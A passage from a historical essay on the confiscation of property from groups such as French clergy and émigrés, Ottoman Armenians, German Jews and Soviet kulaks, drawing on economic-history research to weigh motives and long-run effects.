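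The two findings are compatible if people act on what they expect to need afterward. A town that had lost a third of its people still needed credit and trade, perhaps more than before. A Russian peasant who could not repay his loan, and whose lender would give him no more time, had already lost the benefit of having a lender. Unlike most services, a loan also benefits the customer before he pays for it. Once he has spent the money, he gains by getting rid of the person he owes, so a lender is in more danger than a shipowner who will carry next year's cloth to market.

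Researchers also disagree about the state's role. Weak rulers matter a great deal in the medieval evidence, but the first two waves of pogroms in the Pale broke out under a government that could and did punish rioters. The third wave, after the revolutions of 1917, looks more like the medieval cases. Once law enforcement had collapsed, the Jewish share of the local population affected the risk of a pogrom much more than before, regardless of Jews' occupations. The danger to lenders and grain traders was about the same as in the earlier waves. Policing may therefore have protected Jews in general but done little for creditors.

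Anderson and colleagues started from the view, held by many historians, that Jews were convenient scapegoats. Grosfeld and colleagues reject that view for the Pale of Settlement. The medieval data cannot show whether Jews were attacked as scapegoats or as creditors, because lending was a leading Jewish occupation in most of the cities studied and the records seldom allow a comparison with Jews who did other work.

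In all four studies, the attackers were often not the people who needed the minority. Hindu weavers relied on Muslim merchants to sell their cloth overseas. Protestant lenders, indebted farmers and the shepherds who marched on a royal castle all stood to gain from the Jews' removal, or thought they did, even if it made their town or king poorer.

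## Church and émigré land in the French Revolution

In the French Revolution, elected deputies rather than crowds took the land of the Catholic Church, to pay the state's debts. They then took the land of émigrés (people who had fled abroad) to help pay for a war. Together, these lands made up about a tenth of the country. The Church never recovered the estates that the state sold, but the nobility as a whole kept most of its land because most nobles had not left.

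### A debt and a way to pay it

In 1788 the French crown had an income of 503 million livres. It spent 311 million on the army and government and owed 318 million in payments on its debt of about 4 billion. Bernard Bodinier, who has long studied the records of the land sales, puts the value of the Church's property at about 3 billion livres in *Un acontecimiento en el corazón de la revolución* (2007).

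Joseph II of Austria had already closed many convents and sold their property, and a French finance minister had considered doing something similar. In the autumn of 1789 Talleyrand, himself a bishop, gave the National Assembly a legal argument for selling church land. He said donors had given the land to support certain functions, not to benefit the clergy, so a state that took over those functions could also take the land. The Abbé Maury replied that the Church's property guaranteed everyone else's. He warned other owners that their turn would come if the deputies robbed the clergy.

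On November 2 the Assembly voted 568 to 346 to put all church property at the disposal of the nation, and promised to pay for worship in return. Less than ten weeks earlier, the same deputies had adopted a Declaration of Rights that called property inviolable and sacred.

Few people defended the Church. Some clergy protested, but nobody rebelled over the sales. Farming did not depend on the clergy's skills, since they leased much of their land to tenants. The state promised the clergy a salary as compensation but stopped paying it in September 1794, and the Church had no way to enforce the promise.

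### Land turned into money

Selling so much land would take years, and the treasury was empty. In December 1789 the Assembly decided to sell the first 400 million livres' worth and to issue notes, called assignats, that holders could use to bid for it. The government paid its creditors in assignats, which they could also pass on to someone else. Anyone holding the notes therefore had an interest in the sales going ahead.

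The government then printed far more notes than the land could back (Finley, Franck and Johnson, *The Effects of Land Redistribution*, 2020), and inflation destroyed their value. This benefited buyers greatly, because they had to pay only 12 percent of the price within two weeks and could spread the rest over twelve years. Someone who bid 10,000 livres paid 1,200 up front and owed 8,800. If he paid off the whole debt once assignats had fallen to a quarter of their face value, it cost him only 2,200 in real terms, apart from interest.

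Bodinier finds that buyers usually paid early. He estimates that the state received 40 to 50 percent of the real value of the church land, most of which it sold before the worst inflation, and perhaps a quarter of that of the émigrés' land. The total, about 1.8 billion livres, was still more than three years of the old crown's income, and he thinks the church sales saved the new regime from bankruptcy.

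The Assembly took the Church's land in 1789 so that the state could pay its creditors, but those who still held its debt in 1797 lost about two-thirds of what the state owed them. Leuchter (2017), in *The Most Sacred Right of All*, a history of the Paris stock exchange, describes how the government turned a third of the debt into a new annuity that year and repaid the rest in bonds whose value promptly collapsed.

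### Who bought the land

Church land covered about 6 percent of France, not the 10 percent historians long assumed, though it covered 40 percent of the district of Cambrai. Officials auctioned more than a million lots of church and émigré land. Between 600,000 and 700,000 people bought at least one lot, perhaps one household in ten.

Most buyers got very little land, and half got less than a hectare. Peasants outnumbered middle-class buyers at the church sales but ended up with less than a third of the land, while the middle classes took nearly half. The bishop of Nîmes had predicted in 1789 that the sales would only move property from one rich man to another. Villagers sometimes pooled their money to compete, until the government banned such associations in April 1793. Peasants later gained more land when speculators divided their purchases and resold them, but nobody has measured how much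 more nationwide.

The disappointment had political consequences. In parts of the Sarthe, in western France, peasants had been especially eager to see the Church's land divided, but townspeople bought most of it. The historian Paul Bois found that royalist rebellion was strongest in those places.

### Farming on the former church estates

Because the Church owned much more land in some places than in others, Finley and colleagues could examine how the sales affected farming. For 194 of France's 534 districts, they compared the share of land confiscated from the Church with wheat yields in 1841. They allowed for soil, climate and access to markets, and compared districts only with others in the same region. Where the confiscated share was 10 percentage points higher, yields were about 9 percent higher. Districts with more confiscated land also left less land fallow and had more makers of drainage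 and irrigation pipes nearby.

Their explanation is that the auctions removed legal obstacles. Before the Revolution, an archbishop who wanted to sell land needed special permission from the courts, and lords, villagers and the Church often held overlapping rights to the same field. The auctions gave each lot a single owner, often one rich enough to invest in it. In 1862, farms were larger where the state had confiscated more church land, though the difference was clear only toward the upper end of the range of farm sizes. Finley and colleagues conclude that unequal landholding helped productivity. That conclusion is less secure, because the farm sizes are averages for whole departments, each containing several districts, and tenants rather than rich owners may have run the large farms.

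The yield advantage had disappeared by 1875, as expected if the other districts gradually untangled their property rights too. It reappeared in 1912 and 1929, but only because of two districts, Cambrai and Arles.

Nobody surveyed French farming systematically before 1841, so the Church's districts may already have had better farms. To get around this, the three economists used each district's distance from the nearest bishop's seat. Nearly all of these seats dated from before 1200, and medieval bishops had kept laymen from taking church land nearby. With this method, they estimated that the same 10 points of confiscated land raised yields by more than 50 percent. An effect that much larger is suspicious, because farmers near a bishop's city may have had other advantages. But among 812 church farms and vineyards assessed around 1790, those near a bishopric were valued no higher than those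 farther away.

Comparing districts also cannot show whether France as a whole gained, because inflation and war affected every district. The benefits came from clearing the titles and auctioning the land, and a government could have done both while compensating the Church in full.

### From the Church to people who fled

About 130,000 people left France during the Revolution, some 20,000 of them nobles, according to The Siècle, a podcast on French history. Some joined armies forming across the border to restore the king's power. Early in 1792, as war with Austria approached, the deputies voted to sequester the émigrés' property, then offered to return it to anyone who came home within a month. In July, with the war going badly, they ordered it confiscated. The order applied to people who had been abroad at any time since July 1, 1789, including many who had left long before leaving was an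 offense.

Maury had been right about the émigrés, but the deputies acted to protect their own property. On March 18, 1793, Bertrand Barère urged the National Convention, the new legislature, to break up the émigrés' estates, arguing that many small owners would make the Revolution unshakable. The same day, the Convention set the death penalty for anyone who proposed a general redistribution of land.

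The Convention still extended confiscation to new groups several times. It took the property of people the revolutionary courts had condemned. In early 1794 it voted to confiscate the property of political suspects and use it to help the poor, but it dropped the plan when officials had barely begun to carry it out. In April 1795 it made émigrés' parents hand over their absent child's share of the inheritance in advance. The confiscations then stopped, well short of property owners in general. The game theory discussed earlier suggests that takers can stop at such a point when they feel safe from one another.

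The seizure of church land probably did not cause the seizure of private estates. Talleyrand's argument applied to an institution with public duties and gave the deputies no grounds for taking a family's farm. They needed a new justification in 1792, and they cited treason. Joseph II had sold convents in Austria without confiscating noble estates, and several American states had confiscated Loyalist land without first taking church land. War seems to have mattered more than precedent, but the church sales did make the later confiscations easier. Officials already knew how to list, value and auction an estate, and a government that relied on printed notes could always use more land to back them.

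### Nobles who left and nobles who stayed

The state sold about 1.85 million hectares of land belonging to émigrés and others it treated as enemies, or about 3.5 percent of France. Historians usually estimate that nobles owned between a fifth and a quarter of the country before the Revolution. Even if all the land sold had been theirs, they would have lost between 14 and 18 percent of their land, and their families bought a good deal of it back. They recovered 73 percent in the district of Laval and about a quarter in the Nord. Bodinier concludes that the nobility finally lost only about a tenth of its property. He cites no source for the figure, but it fits these numbers.

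The losses were much heavier in some places. In one region, nobles kept only a third of their former land, according to a thesis summarized on Université Paris 2 Panthéon-Assas's page for the legal historian Jean-Louis Harouel. The estimate of a tenth also leaves out the income nobles lost when the Revolution abolished feudal dues, whether or not they emigrated.

Most nobles stayed in France, and most of those who stayed survived and kept their estates, which some enlarged. In the district of Les Andelys, in Normandy, nobles bought 27 percent of the church land, and the largest buyer was Maupeou, a former chancellor of France, with 1,460 hectares. A few nobles bought land that had belonged to other nobles. The marquis of Talhouet, for example, acquired 540 hectares that had belonged to an émigré. Relatives who remained could protect an absent owner's property by contesting the confiscation,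 divorcing him or buying the estate themselves. Some peasants acted as front men for their former lords.

These landowners could leave, but doing so gave the state its reason for seizing their land. Confiscating émigré land also divided the nobility, because a noble who stayed could tell himself that the law punished conduct rather than birth, and he might profit from the seizures.

A generation later, writers still disputed whether the émigrés had had a real choice. Franke traces the debate in *Die Emigranten der Französischen Revolution und die Debatte um eine Entschädigung*. Germaine de Staël held that the nobles who left in 1790 and 1791 went to seek foreign help against the Revolution and had no need to flee, but that many were in real danger from 1792. Chateaubriand, himself an émigré, maintained that flight had been the only way to stay alive. The confiscation law did not distinguish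 between voluntary and forced flight. During the Terror, a noble who left could lose his land, but he risked losing his life as well if he stayed.

### Why nobody reversed the sales

Buying confiscated land could be dangerous. In the district of Domfront, where royalist rebels were active, attackers killed eight buyers and one tenant between 1794 and 1796, and kidnappers held others for ransom. In August 1793 the village of Roezé decided that only residents who had bought such land should have to march against the rebels. Yet most buyers kept quiet rather than rushing to defend the Republic, and in Bodinier's view the best regime for them was whichever one would guarantee their property.

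Every later regime upheld the land sales. In the Concordat of 1801, Napoleon's agreement with the pope, the Church accepted the sales of its land as final, and the state went back to paying the clergy. Even after foreign armies restored the monarchy in 1814, Louis XVIII's Charter guaranteed the buyers' titles, although the former owners were among his most loyal supporters. Some former owners petitioned him to return their estates, and others threatened the people living on them.

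Émigrés had more success recovering unsold land than sold land. Napoleon let most of them come home and reclaim land the state still held, and Louis XVIII gave back more, including large forests. Their moral claim to the sold land was just as good, but hundreds of thousands of households, some of them rich and influential, would have fought to keep the fields they had bought.

Paying the former owners was a way to satisfy them without taking land back from the buyers. In January 1825 the government proposed an indemnity of just under a billion francs (a franc was worth about the same as the old livre), and it became law in April. It went to émigrés, people condemned by the revolutionary courts, and their heirs. They received government annuities paying 3 percent, issued in five yearly installments, with small claims settled at once. The historian André Gain valued the property that the émigrés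 had lost at almost 1.3 billion, or 815 million after subtracting debts that the state had paid for them. The annuities traded below their face value, so the indemnity was worth less than its nominal amount. It also left out furniture and thirty years of lost rent, but still covered a large part of the loss.

During the bitter debate, one deputy, Girardin, complained that three-quarters of the chamber came from the old privileged orders and were judging their own case, and his colleagues refused to let him finish. Some royalists thought money was not enough and wanted the land itself. Nobody seriously proposed an indemnity for the Church.

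## Confiscation and extermination of Ottoman Armenians and European Jews

Armenians in the Ottoman Empire and Jews under Nazi rule had no way to save their property comparable to that of French nobles, who usually kept their land if they stayed at home during the Revolution. Most of these Armenians and Jews also died. The deportations and massacres that began in 1915 killed about a million Armenians, and Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews. Plunder drew many people into both crimes and made it harder for the victims to escape, but the timing of the seizures and the choice of victims suggest that plunder was not the main reason leaders decided to kill.

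### Armenians before the deportations

In 1893 Armenians were about 8 percent of the population of what is now Turkey, and Greeks about 10 percent. *Human capital transfers and sub-national development* (Arbatlı and Gokmen, 2022) reports that both groups were better educated on average than their Muslim neighbors and handled much of the empire's trade. In the Black Sea province of Trabzon, 29 of 33 exporters were Greek or Armenian, although they made up only 40 percent of the population. Most Armenians, however, were farmers and craftsmen of modest means.

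In the Treaty of Berlin of 1878, the sultan promised the European powers that he would protect the Armenians, but the powers did little to hold him to it. Massacres of Armenians followed across the eastern provinces in the mid-1890s and around the southern city of Adana in 1909. Arbatlı and Gokmen cite an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 civilian deaths between 1894 and 1914. These massacres ruined many families but left most Armenian communities in place.

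The Committee of Union and Progress, the party of the Young Turks, took full control of the government in a 1913 coup. Its leaders wanted a "national economy" controlled by Muslim Turks. In 1914 they abolished the capitulations, the old treaties that gave foreigners legal and commercial privileges in the empire. Ungor (2011), in *Confiscation and Colonization*, a summary of the book he wrote with Mehmet Polatel, argues that abolishing the capitulations let the party turn scattered boycotts and dismissals of Armenians into an empire-wide policy.

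### The Abandoned Properties laws

In the spring of 1915, officials began deporting Armenians toward Syria and Iraq, killing many of them on the way. The deportations and the seizure of property started before any law authorized them. A deportation law followed on May 27, and on May 30 the cabinet promised to give the deportees the equivalent value of what they left behind.

Rules issued on June 10 created the Abandoned Properties Commissions, which eventually numbered 33. Each had three members who answered to the Interior Ministry. A notice posted in the town of Kayseri on June 15 gave Armenians ten days to leave. It ordered them to close their shops with everything inside and sell nothing of value, and promised that they would get everything back on their return. The ministry also stopped Armenians from renting out their houses, sending valuables to relatives abroad or leaving them with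 American missionaries. On August 28 it banned sales to foreigners, and the next day it ordered auctions for the benefit of local Turks.

The Liquidation Law of September 26 required the commissions to list each deportee's property and debts so that courcould dispose of them. A regulation of November 8 specified which ledgers officials should keep. Akçam and Kurt point out in *The Spirit of the Laws* that the government never issued rules for paying the owners, although it continued to acknowledge their ownership. In December 1915 the politician Ahmet Rıza protested in the Ottoman senate that no law could justify throwing a man out of his village and selling his goods. In a report of February 1918, the government admitted that the deportees had still received nothing.

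The Turkish Republic preserved this contradiction. During a secret session of parliament in November 1922, a deputy said that the property now belonged to the state. The treasury secretary corrected him, saying that the state was managing it for people who had disappeared. Under the Treaty of Lausanne, Armenians could recover property in Turkey only if they were present at the property on August 6, 1924, and by then most survivors were abroad.

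### Who received Armenian property

Muslim refugees from the Balkans and the Caucasus received much of the land and housing. The notebook of Talaat Pasha, the interior minister, lists 20,545 buildings, 267,536 acres of land and 76,942 acres of vineyards that the government assigned to settlers in 1915. In 1928 the Republic gave refugees who were using Armenian property the right to title deeds.

Businesses more often went to merchants and local notables. On January 6, 1916, Talaat ordered provincial officials to set up all-Muslim companies to take over Armenian firms, and to sell shares cheaply enough for tradesmen and farmers to buy. Some buyers wanted a quick profit. One man in Kayseri bought a workshop for 200 lira and resold it two days later for 2,000, and the ministry told the local commission to correct this.

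Party leaders took many of the best houses, and ministries chose buildings for their offices. Mustafa Kemal, later the first president of Turkey, bought a house in Ankara that had belonged to an Armenian jeweler named Kasabian, and it became the presidential residence. The total value of the Armenians' losses is uncertain. Ungor reports that the Ottoman government deposited 5 million lira in Berlin in 1916, equivalent to about 30 metric tons of gold. He thinks most of it came from Armenians' bank accounts and the sale of their property.

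### The districts they left

Turkey also lost most of its Greeks, about 1.3 million people, in the flight of 1922 and the population exchange with Greece that followed. To study the long-run effects of both removals, Arbatlı and Gokmen matched the Armenian and Greek shares of the population in the 1893 census to more than 700 modern districts. They left out Istanbul, where both communities had remained. They measured economic activity by each district's brightness at night in 2000, controlling for geography, climate and population density in 1927.

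Districts that once had many Armenians or Greeks are now richer than others. Income per person is about 11 percent higher in districts at the 90th percentile of the historical Armenian share than in those at the 10th, and the equivalent gap for the Greek share is 14 percent. Arbatlı and Gokmen argue that Muslims had learned skills from their Armenian and Greek neighbors. Muslims in these districts were better educated than Muslims elsewhere before the expulsions, and high school completion there is still higher.

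These results do not rule out economic harm from the removals, because the study compares districts with one another and cannot show how rich any of them would have been if the Armenians and Greeks had stayed. Both groups may have settled in more promising places, although villages near their old schools and churches are brighter than other villages in the same district. Land ownership is more unequal today where Armenians had more community buildings, but not where Greeks did. This fits other evidence that local notables took much of the Armenian land, while more of the Greek land went to refugees.

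### The cost of leaving Nazi Germany

About 500,000 Jews lived in Germany in 1933, or 0.77 percent of the population. Nazi officials believed Jews owned up to 20 percent of the country's wealth. In the short version of *Fiscal destruction* (2019), the economic historian Albrecht Ritschl estimates their share of private capital at 0.9 to 1.6 percent.

The Nazis organized a boycott of Jewish businesses on April 1, 1933, and on April 7 a new law removed most Jews from the civil service. No law yet required private companies to dismiss Jews, but many did. Deutsche Bank forced out its chief executive, Oscar Wassermann, by June 1. Over the next five years, many Jewish owners sold their firms below value because of boycotts, threats and pressure from officials.

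Jews who emigrated lost much of their wealth through two measures that dated from the financial crisis of 1931. One was a 25 percent tax on the assets of wealthy people who left Germany. The government lowered the threshold for this flight tax from 200,000 marks to 50,000 in May 1934, according to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German website on teaching history. The other measure was currency control, which required emigrants to leave what remained after tax in blocked accounts. The central bank exchanged only part of this money for foreign currency.

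In the longer paper behind his column, Ritschl (2019), in *Fiscal Destruction*, estimated what share the bank exchanged in each fiscal year, which began in April. His estimates imply the following for an emigrant who owed the tax:

| Year | Share of the remaining money exchanged | Amount taken abroad from 100,000 marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 50% | 37,500 |
| 1934 | 80% | 60,000 |
| 1935 | 35% | 26,250 |
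| 1936 | 19% | 14,250 |
| 1937 | 10% | 7,500 |

The early figures are the least certain. The historian Frank Bajohr put the loss at 20 percent in 1933 and 65 percent in 1934, but he and Ritschl agree that it exceeded 80 percent by 1936. Ritschl's rates are averages for everyone with money in the blocked accounts, including foreign creditors, and Jews probably lost more. In late 1938 the government cut the foreign currency available to emigrants to almost nothing. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Nazi Restrictions, Special Taxes Strip Jews of Wealth*, an emigrant could then take ten marks in cash and sell the rest to the state's Gold Discount Bank for 6.5 percent of its value, if the bank was willing to buy.

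Until 1938, Jews who stayed faced no comparable tax. A family with 100,000 marks in 1937 could keep 7,500 if it left or, for the time being, the whole sum if it stayed. Wealth normally helps people flee, but these rules gave owners a reason to wait. Ritschl suspects that the richest families stayed longest, though there is little evidence on this.

### From registration to forfeiture

After annexing Austria in March 1938, the government began to target the wealth of Jews who had stayed. A decree of April 26 required Jews with assets worth more than 5,000 marks to register them. On the night of November 9, Nazi mobs attacked synagogues, homes and shops across the country in the pogrom known as Kristallnacht. On November 12 the government imposed a fine of 1 billion marks on the Jews themselves. It used the April registration to collect 20 percent of each person's declared wealth, then demanded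 another 5 percent in October 1939. Another decree of November 12 excluded Jews from business, and one of December 3 let officials force Jewish owners to sell.

Many more Jews now tried to leave, but few countries would admit them in large numbers. Even so, about 36,000 left Germany and Austria in 1938 and 77,000 in 1939, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum.

On October 23, 1941, Heinrich Himmler banned Jewish emigration, just as the large deportations from Germany were beginning. A decree of November 25 took away the citizenship and property of every German Jew living abroad, including anyone who left later. Since deportation across the border counted as leaving, officials no longer had to confiscate each deportee's property separately. Elderly Jews signed contracts for places in what they believed was an old-age home at Theresienstadt, which was a ghetto and transit camp. Deportees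 had to hand over a quarter of their remaining cash, and former finance officials reported in 1947 that this money had helped pay for the trains.

Ritschl estimates that Jews in Germany, excluding Austria, owned about 4.5 billion marks in 1938. By 1944 the state had collected some 2.65 billion, or 58 percent, from the following sources:

| Source | Millions of marks |
|---|---|
| Levy after the November 1938 pogrom | 1,127 |
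| Forfeitures under the November 1941 decree | 778 |
| Flight tax from April 1938 | 689 |
| Other confiscations | 54 |

The owners lost far more than 58 percent. They had to live on some of the remainder after losing their jobs and businesses, and private buyers gained much of the rest by paying less than the property was worth.

After the Second World War, restitution laws in the western occupation zones let survivors and heirs reclaim property they could identify. In 1952 West Germany agreed to pay 3 billion marks to Israel and 450 million to Jewish organizations. The Armenians received nothing comparable. Germany had surrendered unconditionally and the Allies occupied it, whereas the Turkish nationalists negotiated the Treaty of Lausanne after winning their war.

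### Firms that lost their Jewish managers

The dismissals hurt German companies. *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) identified the senior managers of all 655 German firms listed on the Berlin stock exchange in 1932. Managers of Jewish origin held 15.8 percent of the positions. They were more likely than their colleagues to have a university degree, and they sat on the boards of five other companies on average, compared with two for other managers. About a third of their positions had changed hands by the end of 1933, and almost no Jewish managers remained by 1938.

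The three economists compared firms that had employed Jewish managers in 1932 with firms that had not, before and after the Nazis took power. The average firm in the first group lost 22 percent of its managers. Its share price fell by about 10 percent relative to the other firms and had not recovered by 1943, when the data end. Dividends fell by about 7.5 percent, and the annual return on assets by 4.1 percentage points.

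The effect was also large among firms the government favored, and it remained when Huber and colleagues controlled for Jewish shareholders and for firms the public saw as Jewish. This suggests that these firms did not suffer simply because the regime disliked them. Share prices fell only where the Jewish managers had made up much of the firm's university-educated management or had held many of its links to other companies. Losing managerial experience alone made no clear difference.

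Huber and colleagues estimate that the dismissals reduced the combined value of the listed firms by 1.8 percent of Germany's annual output. In 1936 that would have been about 1.4 billion marks, somewhat more than the state raised from the 1938 levy. They assume that other firms neither gained nor lost from the dismissals, and they leave out Jews who worked in smaller firms, universities and hospitals. Shareholders bore the loss while the treasury received the levy, so officials had little reason to weigh one against the other.

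### Whether greed drove the killing

The historian Götz Aly made the best-known case that plunder sustained the Nazi regime. In *Hitler's Beneficiaries*, he argued that robbing Jews and occupied countries let the government spare ordinary Germans from heavy taxes. He claimed that most of them had more to spend during the war than before it and supported Hitler partly for that reason.

Ritschl replies that Germany's Jews owned far too little for this. In 1942 the government charged property owners about 8 billion marks to buy their way out of a real estate tax, three times what it collected from Germany's Jews between 1938 and 1944. His figures do not cover occupied Europe, which Aly also counted, but Buggeln, in *Was Nazi Germany an “Accommodating Dictatorship”?*, thinks Aly exaggerated the contribution of plunder from occupied Europe too. Buggeln also disputes that the regime favored the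 poor. The richest 1 percent of Germans increased their share of national income from 11.3 percent in 1934 to 16.3 percent in 1938, while the government held down wages. Wartime taxes came increasingly from income and profits, which gives Aly some support, but when Buggeln compares Germany with Britain and the United States, he finds that Aly's argument fails.

Small total gains could still have mattered to the people who received them. A family that bought a deported neighbor's furniture cheaply at auction had a reason not to want the neighbor back, regardless of how much of the war such auctions paid for. The size of the proceeds is also poor evidence of what the Nazis hoped to gain, since they believed that Jews were enormously rich. According to Ritschl, this belief seems to have encouraged the turn toward expropriation in 1936.

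The killing is much harder to explain by greed. The 1938 registration gave officials a fairly accurate idea of what Germany's Jews owned. When the large deportations began in late 1941, the state had only about 0.8 billion marks left to collect from them. Most of the Jews the Nazis murdered lived in Poland and the Soviet Union, and many were poor. If greed had determined who died, the Nazis would have had little reason to hunt down penniless families in remote villages.

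In the Ottoman case, deportation and confiscation happened almost together, so the choice of victims reveals more about motive than the order of events does. The government deported poor Armenian villagers but left most Armenians in Istanbul alone, including many rich merchants, and let them keep their property, even in other parts of the country. Foreign diplomats in the capital may have made officials more cautious there, but a government that mainly wanted money would have had good reason to start with Istanbul. Ungor concludes that the party's leaders acted out of ideology and that there was probably no plan for the property at the start.

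Local people often had material motives. The historian Ümit Kurt told Ketsemanian (2013), in *The Confiscation of Armenian Properties*, that the prospect of booty helped recruit local collaborators, whom the government needed because only neighbors knew who was Armenian. He added that party leaders understood that people who kept Armenian property would have a stake in the deportations. Kurt does not think ideology and material interest can be separated. That seems right for a notable who hated his Armenian competitors and wanted their shops, but less true of Talaat, who overruled profiteers when they got in the way of building a Muslim business class.

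Confiscation also made the victims easier to kill. An Armenian who could not sell his house had less money for food on the march or for bribes to the guards, and other countries were less willing to admit a German Jew who had lost her savings. Ungor argues that each loss left Armenians with fewer ways to escape or resist.

War made both governments less afraid of how outsiders might respond. Britain, France and Russia warned in May 1915 that they would hold Ottoman officials personally responsible for the massacres, but they were already fighting the empire and had little more to threaten it with. Germany, the empire's ally, did not stop the deportations, although its consuls reported on them in detail. The Nazis had considered a special levy on Jews in 1936 but put it off, possibly because they feared foreign retaliation. By late 1941 they were at war with most of the countries that might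 have retaliated.

### Why usefulness and assimilation failed

The Ottoman government knew that Armenians did work it needed. In July 1915 the Interior Ministry told three provinces to harvest the deportees' fields and asked how many soldiers or laborers they would need. But the Young Turks objected partly to Armenians' success in business, since they wanted Muslims to have those businesses. Ungor finds that hatred of Armenians was especially widespread among Turkish merchants, who stood to gain customers. Some Germans likewise pushed out Jewish managers to advance their own careers.

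Robin Hanson's argument that integration protects a minority should have applied especially well to Germany's Jews. The Jewish business elite was almost indistinguishable from the rest of the German elite, marriages between Jews and Christians were common, and many people of Jewish descent were Christians themselves. But the early Nazi laws counted anyone with one Jewish grandparent as a Jew for many purposes, so people could not escape the classification by integrating. Firms dismissed Christians on these grounds in 1933. Most other wealthy Germans could tell from the same rule that they were safe, so they had little fear of being next.

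When Ottoman authorities in Aleppo asked whether Protestant and Catholic Armenians should also lose their property, the ministry answered that the measures applied to all Armenians. Conversion to Islam saved some people, but the German consul in Trabzon observed that the government could deport converts too.

Close family ties protected some German Jews. The regime usually put off deporting Jews married to non-Jews, partly because it did not want to provoke their relatives. Most Jews who survived openly in Germany until 1945 had a non-Jewish husband or wife. Friends, colleagues and business partners, who had less to lose and could sometimes gain, rarely gave such protection.

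## Soviet dekulakization and Chinese land reform

The communist governments of Russia and China chose their victims by wealth, not by ancestry as the Ottoman and Nazi governments did, and officials could change who counted as wealthy. In both Russia and China, peasants divided the landlords' estates among themselves, and the state later took the land from the peasants.

### War Communism

After seizing power in November 1917, the Bolsheviks declared the estates of the nobility and the Church state property, nationalized the banks and repudiated Russia's foreign debts. They took over large-scale industry in June 1918 and even workshops with one or two workers by November 1920. Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, find that these measures raised little money. Peasant communities had divided up most of the land themselves, often including farms that neighbors had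 enclosed under a prewar reform.

The government also needed food for the cities and the army, so from the summer of 1918 it requisitioned grain. In 1919 it began setting each region a quota, at prices far below the market. Peasants now had little reason to grow more than they ate, though the historian Lars Lih has pointed out that this would have been true even without requisitioning, because there was almost nothing for them to buy.

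Harrison and Markevich estimate output on what became Soviet territory as a percentage of its 1913 level:

| | 1917 | 1919 | 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 80 | 53 | 45 |
| Large-scale industry | 73 | 17 | 16 |
| Transport | 79 | 27 | 21 |
| National income per person | 77 | 41 | 37 |

Harrison and Markevich think confiscation probably did more than the civil war to start the collapse. Output fell fastest in 1918, before the heaviest fighting, and the decline was concentrated in the industries that the state nationalized early. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants cut the area they sowed by a fifth in provinces with fighting and by 12 percent in provinces without any. War also disrupted trade in the peaceful provinces, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of confiscation, but it supports Assadi's argument that insecure property impoverishes the takers too. Drought followed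 in 1921, and more than five million people may have died of hunger and disease.

By March 1921 the peasants of Tambov province were in revolt and the sailors at the Kronstadt naval base had mutinied. That month, in *Lenin Explains the Tax in Kind and the New Policy*, Lenin (1921) proposed to replace requisitioning with a fixed tax in farm produce and let peasants sell the rest. This New Economic Policy also returned small businesses to private hands. Later that year Lenin admitted that requisitioning had been a fundamental cause of the crisis. According to Siegelbaum's *Lenin Introduces NEP*, most economic indices were at or near their prewar levels by 1926–27, though Harrison and Markevich estimate that average income was still below its prewar level in 1929.

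### Why the state went back to confiscation

Assadi cites the Soviet Union's acceptance of limited property rights after War Communism as evidence that complex economies need them, but that acceptance lasted less than a decade for peasants.

The trouble began when the government, which wanted cheap grain for the cities and for export, paid so little that many peasants held grain back or fed it to their animals. *The Role of the OGPU in Dekulakization, Mass Deportations, and Special Resettlement* (Viola, 2000) describes how a war scare in 1927 turned this into a political crisis. Officials began to call unsold grain "hoarding" and private sales "speculation", and brigades went back to the villages to take grain by force. Taxes on better-off households rose steeply. From the summer of 1929, a household that missed its delivery quota could face a fine of five times the shortfall.

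Some peasants responded by selling animals and machinery to pay what they owed or to escape the label of kulak, the Russian word for a rich peasant. By the government's count, kulaks fell from 3.9 to 2.2 percent of the peasant population in the Russian republic between 1927 and 1929, and from 3.8 to 1.4 percent in Ukraine. Kulaks also cut the area they sowed by at least 40 percent. This gave local officials a new reason to seize farms quickly, before the owners could sell or slaughter everything of value.

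Harrison and Markevich argue that Stalin had learned at the front that an army needs a government able to control the food supply. War Communism had ruined the economy, but the Bolsheviks had won the civil war. Many party members disliked the private traders and prosperous farmers who had reappeared under the New Economic Policy, and by 1929 Stalin had defeated the leaders who wanted to keep it.

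Requisitioning had failed because peasants with their own fields could respond by planting less. On a collective farm, officials could set the sowing plan and take the state's share before the members received theirs, so Stalin could expect to get more grain even if the country grew less.

### Who counted as a kulak

A decree of May 1929 listed several signs of a kulak household, including regularly hiring workers, owning a mill, renting out machinery, and trading or lending money. One sign was enough if the household's income exceeded a set level, and regional authorities could adjust the criteria. Most kulaks had only somewhat more land and a few more animals than their neighbors. Viola reports that in the grain regions kulaks produced 10.2 percent of output in 1927 and 5.7 percent in 1929. Poorer peasants who sided with kulaks risked being called "sub-kulaks" and treated the same way.

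A party commission proposed in December 1929 that most kulaks should work on collective farms without voting rights, and become full members after three to five years of good conduct. Stalin and his allies wanted something harsher. On January 30, 1930, the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, ordered local officials to dispossess around 3 to 5 percent of peasant households, more than the official statistics had counted as kulaks. The Dmitriev Affair's *“Special” Settlements, 1930-1933* (2020) gives the wording of the first two of its three categories:

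| Category | Definition | Planned treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First | "activists, engaged in counter-revolutionary activities" | Camp or execution for 60,000 people, exile for their families |
| Second | "exploiters", but less active opponents | Exile of 150,000 households to remote regions |
| Third | All other kulaks | Resettlement outside the collective farms |

All three groups lost their property, as the history website Communist Crimes notes. The rules let an exiled family take about half a ton of belongings, including two months of food.

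The Politburo set regional quotas before anyone had named the victims. Ukraine had to send 15,000 people to camps and 30,000 to 35,000 households into exile. Belorussia had to send 4,000 to 5,000 people to camps and 6,000 to 7,000 households into exile. Village meetings of poor peasants and collective farmers then helped draw up the exile lists. In the Urals the slogan was "better to overcount kulaks than to undercount them".

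The OGPU, the political police, arrested 283,717 people in the first category between January and October 1930, nearly five times the number planned. The OGPU itself classified only 124,889 of them as kulaks. Others were priests, former traders and former landlords. That year, three-man panels had about 19,000 people shot without a proper trial. In 1930 and 1931 the police deported about 1.8 million people, many of whom arrived in places without housing. Estimates of deaths from the campaign range from about 530,000 to 600,000, excluding deaths in the wider famine that followed.

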